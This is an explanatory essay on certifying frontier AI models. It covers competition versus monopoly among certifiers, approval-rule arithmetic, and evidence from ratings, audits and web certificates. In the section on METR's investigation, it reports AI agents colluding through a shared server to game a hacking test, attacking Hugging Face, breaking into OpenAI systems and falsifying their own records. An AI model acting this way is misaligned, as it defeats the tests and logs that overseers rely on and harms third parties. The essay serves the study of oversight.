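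In his 2011 essay *Arrogance in Business Planning*, Vixie proposed a test for whether a technology belongs to the internet's shared infrastructure: must everyone run it together, or do "the physics allow for competition"? He thought the DNS root had to be cooperative. If an alternate root ever made money, imitators would follow, and they could all sell the same names to different customers, so being first would give no advantage.

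By this test, certification and hosting can both be competitive. A dozen rival certifiers could judge the same model and each report would still make sense, although some certifiers might become less strict. Ten websites can offer the same file, and every copy will work. Vixie's test is a good guide to whether rival systems can function, but it is a poor guide to whether they are safe, because a dangerous model may also function perfectly well.

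Keeping a list of who is responsible for each frontier model, and whom to call in an emergency, is one part of oversight that does look cooperative. Vixie applied the DNS argument to the public records of who holds which internet addresses, which network operators consult when something goes wrong. The official records accept transfers only under certain conditions. If companies set up rival records to escape those conditions, he argued, the same addresses would inevitably appear under different holders. Rival lists of who is responsible for each model would conflict in the same way. Officials can use a hash to identify a model's file without any central authority, but not to find out who is running it. Several certifiers could still compete while using one shared list of contacts.

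### Should AI have its own ICANN?

Governments have considered the idea. Kurtis Lindqvist, the head of ICANN, said in AFP's *'Splinternets' threat to be avoided, says web address controller* (2025) that proposals for AI ranged from independent governance along ICANN's lines to a dedicated United Nations agency. He compared this to the range of proposals for the internet in the late 1990s.

Mueller now speaks more favourably of ICANN. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, an article on his 2025 book about ICANN, reports that he considers its form of non-state governance "clearly preferable" to the alternatives. He praises ICANN for refusing to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine, and suggests that governments consider industry self-regulation or international arrangements for AI before they tighten national controls. In 2001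 he compared ICANN with a freer market, but in the book he compares it with state control. His newer argument supports taking release decisions away from the White House, but it doesn't settle whether one private body or several should make them.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, also presents ICANN as a success. It describes ICANN as polycentric, meaning that it has several centres of decision-making, because governments, companies, engineers and civil society all take part. But these groups share control of a single root, so their cooperation is not evidence that competing registries would work.

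Other writers think the comparison fails because AI has nothing like a root. Chris McElroy, whose article started the exchange with Datysgeld, asked whether the lack of a root makes AI easier or harder to govern. Datysgeld replied that ICANN could be captured because everyone needs the same root for names to work everywhere, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights, retrain the model and run it independently.

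Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has held several posts in ICANN, doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he points out that ICANN has a steady income because each domain name is unique and registries can charge for it. A body that certified AI models would need another source of income. Mok doesn't think ICANN can be a model for AI governance, but he would like AI governance to include civil society, as ICANN did from the start. Sophia Bekele is more critical in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She agrees that AI governance can't simply copy the internet's, and wants anyone who looks to ICANN for lessons to study the disputes over its decisions first.

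*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a different template proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template. Industry funding would answer Mok's question about money, but the new body would be another official gatekeeper, and developers would have no way around it.

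Uniqueness becomes important again when AI agents need public addresses. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, calls her reaction to ICANN as a model for AI "complicated", because it provides useful infrastructure but regulates very little. In *Know your .agent!*, Dyson (2026) supports a foundation that was preparing to apply to ICANN for .agent, a TLD for AI agents that deal with the public. The agents' owners would have to accept rules on transparency and liability. Dyson would also require insurance, since she trusts an insurer with its own money at risk more than a marketing firm.

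Two organisations could certify the same agent, but they could not both run .agent without bringing back the problem of duplicate names. Dyson expected ICANN to decide on the application in 2027, and named Unstoppable Domains, a blockchain company that already sells names outside the official root, as a possible rival bidder.

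## Do more certifiers mean weaker checks?

Rival certifiers can assess the same AI model without causing confusion, but their assessments can still be wrong. Adding certifiers weakens the check when a developer needs only one approval and can choose and pay the certifier that gives it. It can strengthen the check when release requires two or more independent approvals. Most evidence from other industries fits this pattern, though some monopoly certifiers have also failed badly.

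### Five honest certifiers

Suppose five certifiers test carefully and have no reason to please anybody, but each still wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous models it sees and wrongly refuses 20% of the safe ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one certifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

The group's error rates depend on how many approvals a developer needs. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give the chance that at least k of n reviewers approve a project:

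Chance of approval = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here p is the chance that a single reviewer approves, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. For a dangerous model p is 0.05, and for a safe one it is 0.8. Two cases are easy to work out by hand:

- **Any one of five.** A dangerous model fails only if all five certifiers refuse it, and the chance of that is 0.95^5, or 0.774. The other 22.6% get through. A safe model fails only if all five are wrong, which has a chance of 0.2^5, or 0.03%.
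- **Any two of five.** A dangerous model fails if nobody approves it (0.774) or if exactly one certifier does (5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 0.204). That leaves 2.3% that get through. A safe model fails if nobody approves it (0.0003) or if exactly one certifier does (5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4, or 0.0064), which comes to 0.7%.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier working alone | 5% | 20% |
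| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| All five | Almost none | 67.2% |

Suppose certifiers review 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. A single certifier would clear two or three of the dangerous models and hold back 190 safe ones. With five certifiers, if one approval were enough, about 11 dangerous models would get through and almost no safe ones would be held back. If developers needed approval from two of the five, about one dangerous model would get through and six safe ones would be held back.

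The two-approval rule therefore produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single certifier. A developer with a safe model could stop after its second approval, and on these figures it would usually need only two or three tests. But as Sah and Stiglitz explain in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), requiring more approvals from a committee of fixed size keeps out more bad projects only by rejecting more good ones.

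Requiring only one approval can still be the right rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that with two reviewers, the choice between requiring one approval and requiring both depends on the cases where the reviewers disagree. On the figures above, two certifiers would disagree about 32% of safe models and 9.5% of dangerous ones. If one model in twenty is dangerous, a disagreement is 64 times as likely to concern a safe model as a dangerous one. Requiring one approval is then better unless releasing a dangerous model does more than 64 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

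In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz wrote that the conditions favouring one-approval systems "appear to be more plausible" than the opposite. But they were writing about economic projects, and in 1985 they added that the case for the stricter rule may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect others. A model that helped criminals shut down a hospital could easily do more than 64 times as much damage as making a customer wait a month for a useful model.

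### The unilateralist's curse

The 22.6% is an example of a wider problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Even if all of them want only the common good, the action will happen more often than it should, because whoever most overestimates its benefits decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

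The name "unilateralist's curse" adapts the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders' estimates are evidence that the price is too high, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error. Suppose the action is harmful, and p is the chance that one person mistakes it for beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same calculation as for the five certifiers. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero (a standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread), the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%.

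Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or defer to an institution that decides for everybody. Someone who can't consult the others can ask how good the action would be if all of them had judged it harmful, and go ahead only if it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, the estimate a person should require before acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, disputes the common belief that the curse affects everyone, because people who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid it.

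A certifier that followed this advice would become stricter each time a rival opened. If developers could choose their certifier, it would also lose business to rivals that ignored the advice.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal caution might have made history worse. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that unilateral action may have helped because other pressures, such as excessive respect for authority, made people act too rarely.

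A gatekeeper that refuses too many models could be such a pressure, and this is the strongest argument for giving developers another route to approval. But that route could require more than one approval. Suppose one of five certifiers has a grudge against Larkspur and refuses every model it submits. If a model needs approval from any two of the five, Larkspur must get both approvals from the other four, and its safe models would fail only 2.7% of the time.

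### Shared tests and rubber stamps

If five certifiers run the same tests and interpret the results the same way, they reach the same verdict on every model and make the same mistakes. Whether a developer needs one approval, two or five then makes no difference, and the error rates return to those of a single certifier, 5% and 20%.

Certifiers that share some of their tests lose part of the gain. Suppose shared tests settle half of all cases, so the five certifiers automatically agree on those, and they judge the other half independently. The two-approval rule would then clear 3.6% of dangerous models and refuse 10.3% of safe ones, which is half the improvement over a single certifier that fully independent judgments would bring. Laboratories that all downloaded the same public test questions might do worse.

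A certifier that approves everything does even more harm. If one of the five does this, every dangerous model passes under a rule that requires only one approval. If the rule requires two, a developer needs just one mistaken approval from the other four, so 18.5% of dangerous models pass. Requiring three approvals cuts this to 1.4%. The number of approvals the law should require therefore depends heavily on whether competition tends to produce certifiers that approve everything.

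### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Bond issuers generally pay the agencies that rate their bonds, but investors are the ones who need accurate ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and many regulators hoped more competition would improve it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival.

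Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how S&P and Moody's behaved in industries where they faced more or less competition, using data from 1995 to 2006. The ratings got worse in three ways as Fitch's share rose:

- S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, especially to companies with a lot of debt, which care most about them.
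- Ratings became a poorer guide to the interest that investors demanded. The link between the two weakened by about a third between industries with low and high competition.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer "investment grade". Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

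Becker and Milbourn argue that competition gives rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations. An agency that is strict today upsets a paying customer in the hope of earning more later from its good name. Competition reduces those later earnings, and a bond may run for ten or twenty years before anyone can be sure the rating was wrong. Becker and Milbourn reject certifier shopping as the explanation because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't make a bad rating disappear by going elsewhere.

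This is the best-known evidence that competition lowers certifiers' standards, but it has weaknesses and is disputed. Fitch did not enter industries at random, and the fall from 7.7 to 2.2 comes from one version of the analysis, which used only S&P's ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown fastest where borrowing was booming, and found no sign of it. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

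Evidence from ratings of governments' debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been lenient to win business. Pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

Competition can also help. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies, whose ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. Other researchers found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Unlike bond raters, analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and they make short-term forecasts that soon prove right or wrong.

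AI developers may shop for a favorable certifier more than bond issuers shop for a favorable rating. An agency can rate a company from its published accounts, even if the company objects. But issuers of complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding the data. A developer that controls access to its model can likewise avoid an unwanted assessment by refusing the certifier access.

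### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and a driver whose car passes is more likely to come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether garages with more rivals passed a larger share of cars.

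Garages that inspected cars were more lenient when they had more rivals nearby. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each nearby rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have had about three times that effect.

Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons that point to cheating as the reason garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. To help rule out innocent explanations, such as healthier cars in busy neighbourhoods, they allowed for each car's model, age and mileage. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, did not pass more cars when rivals were close. The effect of competition was strong for cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate,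 and close to zero for newer ones. It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

New garages reacted most strongly. They had few regular customers and could not use discounts to attract more. Yet a new garage with no rival nearby was stricter than an established one, so newcomers were not simply less honest.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not definitively proved that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. The effect is also small compared with the cheating that goes on anyway. They cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The average New York garage had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, enough to explain only a few cars in every hundred. Drivers can go farther than that, so the study probably misses some competition. But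 even a garage with no rivals nearby wants its customers' repair business, and that may matter more than the number of rivals.

### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat trial

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, but not how many auditors there were. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit team could take on only 15 factories a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off anybody who filed a false report. But factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements.

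Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a trial that covered 473 factories for two years. Half of them stayed in the existing system. The researchers made four changes for the others:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
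3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The researchers also sent technicians to factories in the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the technicians found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the technicians'.

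Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction.

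Because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems by lottery, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of bond ratings and car tests. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements, though Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Some false reporting also survived, since 39% of the new system's particulate readings still fell just below the limit, against 14% in the technicians' checks.

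The results also depended on the Gujarat regulator acting on unfavorable reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories at least once. If it had ignored the reports, accurate auditing would have given factories no reason to change.

Gujarat adopted the main reform in 2015. J-PAL reports that factories across the state now pay a fixed amount and that software assigns auditors to them at random, so neither the factories nor the officials can choose who audits whom.

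### Breast implants and an invented hip

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a riskier medical device needs a certificate from a notified body. These bodies are usually private organisations, and member states designate them to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. One certificate is enough to sell the device in every member state, so a lenient body in one country can affect patients in all of them.

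TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, so PIP knew when to hide the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, when several hundred thousand women around the world already had PIP implants.

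The PIP case is weak evidence of certifier shopping, though people often cite it to show what is wrong with private certifiers. PIP deceived its certifier rather than finding one that didn't care. A public monopoly that announced its visits might have missed the silicone too. The rules also required little of notified bodies. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that they had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices themselves, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules.

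More direct evidence on shopping for a lenient certifier comes from 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented metal hip joint whose design resembled one that had already harmed patients. They approached several notified bodies and found one in the Czech Republic that was willing to approve it. One sting can't show how common such bodies were, but if a single approval is enough, a manufacturer with a bad product needs to find only one.

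The EU then made surprise visits compulsory and supervised notified bodies much more closely. Some gave up the work or lost their status, and those that remained could not keep up with reassessing thousands of existing devices under stricter rules that took effect in 2021. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid device shortages. Stricter control of certifiers had led to the kind of bottleneck that having many certifiers is supposed to prevent.

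### Web certificates and public logs

The web relies on an even more open one-approval system. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate attesting that the server belongs to the bank. Browsers accept these certificates from dozens of companies, known as certificate authorities, and in general any of them can issue one for any website. A bank that chooses its own authority carefully is therefore still at risk from another authority's mistakes.

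In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in by July but did not tell the public. The break-in became public at the end of August, after a user in Iran noticed a warning in Chrome. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

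DigiNotar's customers had not asked it to be lenient, so this was a failure of security and candour. But because one authority's approval was enough, a small company's failure endangered Google's users, and better behaviour by the large authorities would not have protected them.

Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Each version of a log carries a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, so anyone who monitors the log can detect an attempt to delete or alter an entry. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to come with proof that they are in the logs. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate, often within hours or days, without relying on the authority to report it, but they do not prevent the authority from issuing one.

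In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate it had never requested for one of its own domain names. Symantec, then among the biggest authorities, had issued it in a test. Further investigation uncovered many more faults. Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017, and by late 2018 Chrome no longer trusted Symantec's old certificates.

Competition among authorities also brought benefits. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in 2015, issues certificates automatically and for free, and it helped make encryption normal for small websites. Other authorities could not easily respond by lowering their standards, because browser makers set those standards and could shut out any authority that ignored them. The browser makers also did not depend on the authorities' fees.

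AI certificates would be harder to police in this way because nobody can tell at a glance whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas Google knows whether it requested a certificate. The web logs also record only issued certificates. A similar log for AI models would not show that Larkspur had tried four other laboratories first, unless laboratories also had to record their refusals and abandoned tests.

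### When there is only one certifier

A monopoly does not guarantee strict or useful checks. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more official inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports that they roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year, at a random half of the factories in a larger sample. Inspectors found more violations and threatened more closures, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the actual penalties were too many steps away from the inspection.

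Reviews by foreign regulators made aviation more cautious after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify the design of an American airliner, and it approved the 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had great influence over the FAA even though it could not choose another American certifier. Before the crashes, authorities abroad had largely relied on the FAA's judgement. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European officials insisted on their own review before they let it fly again.

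Competition doesn't always corrupt firms either. In a theoretical model of market misconduct, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that many small competitors need not behave badly if they respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction. A laboratory that specialised in biological risks might have less reason to undercut one that specialised in hacking. This would offer little reassurance, though, if the law let a developer choose the specialist least likely to object.

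### What decides the outcome

The number of certifiers matters less than the rules around them. Gujarat's auditors reported far more truthfully after the rules for assigning, paying and checking them changed, while the number of competing auditors stayed the same. The web's certificate authorities became easier to discipline once public logs showed which certificates they had issued. In New York, each extra rival did make garages more lenient, but only slightly, and only where garages had customers to lose.

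The number of approvals a developer needs probably matters most for safety. If one approval is enough, each new certifier adds another chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and a single certifier that approves everything makes the others' checks useless. If a developer needs two or three approvals, extra certifiers can reduce both the risk of approving unsafe models and the risk of rejecting safe ones, provided that they use different tests and most of them are honest.

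Certifiers' honesty depends largely on who chooses and pays them, which is a current problem for the private firms that already assess AI developers. The Gujarat results suggest that central assignment and payment work well together with surprise checks, and the older system there shows that strict written rules achieve little without these measures. Repeating an AI certifier's tests would require access to the model and a lot of computing power, but not a better test than the certifier's own.

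Fast feedback may be the hardest feature to reproduce. An investor learns within months whether a stock analyst was right, and a website's owner can recognise a false certificate on sight. A wrongly cleared AI model might do no visible harm for a year, or do harm that nobody traces back to it. In the meantime, a careless certifier could gain many satisfied customers.

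## Who besides the government can vouch for a frontier model?

Several organisations outside the American government already test frontier models and publish their findings, but they can examine a closed model only on terms its developer accepts. California has passed laws that give such organisations official standing as certifiers, and members of Congress have proposed going further. None of these measures lets a certifier clear a model for release, and the most ambitious one would make certifiers report to the gatekeeper.

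### The certifiers that exist now

METR, a nonprofit research group in California, studies how well AI agents work without supervision and how they misbehave. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Its Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

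Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of frontier developers routine. AVERI does not test models itself. It wants auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally, because testing one finished model can miss much of the danger. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short tests with limited access, and the highest would be strict enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

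The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it has no authority over releases in the United States. Developers give it early access by agreement, and it can't stop a launch. It is far better funded than its American counterpart. The UK government also has its own intelligence services, which partly answers the objection that outside testers can't see classified information about threats. An American developer that thought the US government had refused its model unfairly could get a well-informed second opinion from the institute.

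Nobody outside the August briefing can be sure that developers may still share models with foreign governments, which Conner lists among the open questions about the secret White House framework. If a foreign institute counts as one of the "trusted partners" in June's executive order, it gets a model only after the American government does, and Washington has a say in whether it gets the model at all. The export controls on Mythos and Fable were even stricter because they covered foreign nationals. Similar controls on an unreleased model would presumably bar British testers entirely.

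### Why access is the main limit

The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers, so before release nobody else can run it without permission. After release a certifier can buy access like any other customer, but it must test the model with safeguards on and without seeing the developer's internal records. The safeguards may also obstruct its work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already available to the public, to analyse records of a cyberattack. OpenAI's safeguards interfered with the analysis until the company switched some of them off for METR.

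Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model for as long as they like, so certifiers can examine these models more freely than any others. Open-weight models are also the hardest to withdraw.

A law can provide access that developers would not offer. The European Union has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts since 1 June, as The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports. If the panel warns that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, the European Commission can investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Neither step requires the developer's consent, but the Commission must agree to act.

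### METR's investigation of OpenAI

The fullest example of outside scrutiny so far began with a test that went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, on tens of thousands of agents. To pass, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way.

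OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all downloaded software from the same server. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how the agents had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

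Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. At least 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified part of their records, so that the records showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

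OpenAI controlled most of the terms. The investigators agreed with the company on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out several questions that a gatekeeper would want answered:

- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern;
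- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

It also left out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR kept the right to describe the general terms of the arrangement. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report.

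The quality of the findings depended heavily on how much OpenAI shared. For the first visit, which lasted two days, the company supplied about 285 agent records chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided nearly 1,200 records from a broader search, which led the team to revise its account substantially. The team had thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the cheating. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. This is good evidence that the final set was nearly complete, and METR would not have had it if the inquiry had ended after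 two days as planned.

### Who paid, and with what effect

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is 4% of the annual budget that the Associated Press reports for the American government's own AI testing centre. OpenAI also raised METR's speed limit for using the models tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). The investigators needed this because many of the roughly 1,300 records were millions of tokens long.

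The credits paid for agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The agent that analysed the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis were lying, but could not rule this out.

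Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on AI to do the reading. The Next Web reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also criticized it for using flawed tools to make up for far too little human time. METR replied that three people could not have read the material in six days without AI. Both points are fair. A certifier with its own money could have used another company's model or hired more readers, but it would still have needed OpenAI to hand over the records.

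Although METR refused a fee, it still had an incentive to be lenient. It acknowledges that it wants good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions. Auditors who depend on repeat business have a similar reason for restraint, but METR is unusually candid about it.

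A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted a law to compel companies that refused. The board can issue subpoenas and doesn't have to negotiate its questions with the airline.

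Despite these limits, the investigation gave the public far more detail than a company statement would have, including facts that embarrassed OpenAI. But it did not produce a certificate, and nobody could tell from it whether OpenAI's next model would be safe to release.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more formal role for private certifiers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving developers to regulate themselves would not protect the public. Their alternative has these steps:

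1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. For self-driving cars, this could be a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

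A company could leave a slow or clumsy regulator for a better one, but it would still need one that the government had licensed. Competition would therefore take place inside the official system. The nearest equivalent in the DNS is the competition among companies that sell names under ICANN's rules, which offers little to someone who objects to the rules themselves.

The weak point is measuring outcomes. Car accidents are easy to count, so a lax regulator would soon have bad figures. For frontier models, the outcomes that worry governments most are rare disasters. A regulator with poor tests and one with excellent tests could both report no disasters for years, and companies would have good reason to prefer the cheaper one.

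In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examined how a government should reward private regulators. They simulated AI companies that could behave safely or cut corners, and regulators that could invest in good tests or economise. Companies and regulators copied whichever strategies earned the most. In the simulations, paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty, could easily backfire. They recommended paying regulators unless the government found that they had missed something they should have caught.

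Suppose a developer called Larkspur follows the rules when a careful certifier tests its models but breaks them when a lax one does. In this invented example, the lax certifier catches 40% of violations, careful testing costs $200,000 more than lax testing, and the government's reward is $1 million.

| Payment rule | Careful certifier earns | Lax certifier earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching a violation | −$200,000 | $400,000 |
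| Always, except after a missed violation | $800,000 | $400,000 |

The bounty pays a certifier for finding violations, so a careful certifier that deters them loses money. It would keep its payment under the other rule.

The table assumes that the government finds every violation the lax certifier misses. If it finds only a share *s* of them, the lax certifier earns $1 million × (1 − 0.6*s*) on average, which is less than the careful one's $800,000 only when *s* is above one third. A government that hired certifiers because it couldn't test models itself might not find that many. The simulations and this example both depend on assumed payoffs, so they can't predict how real certifiers would behave, but they illustrate a mistake a legislature could easily make.

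### California's two laws

California came closest to putting the idea into practice in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

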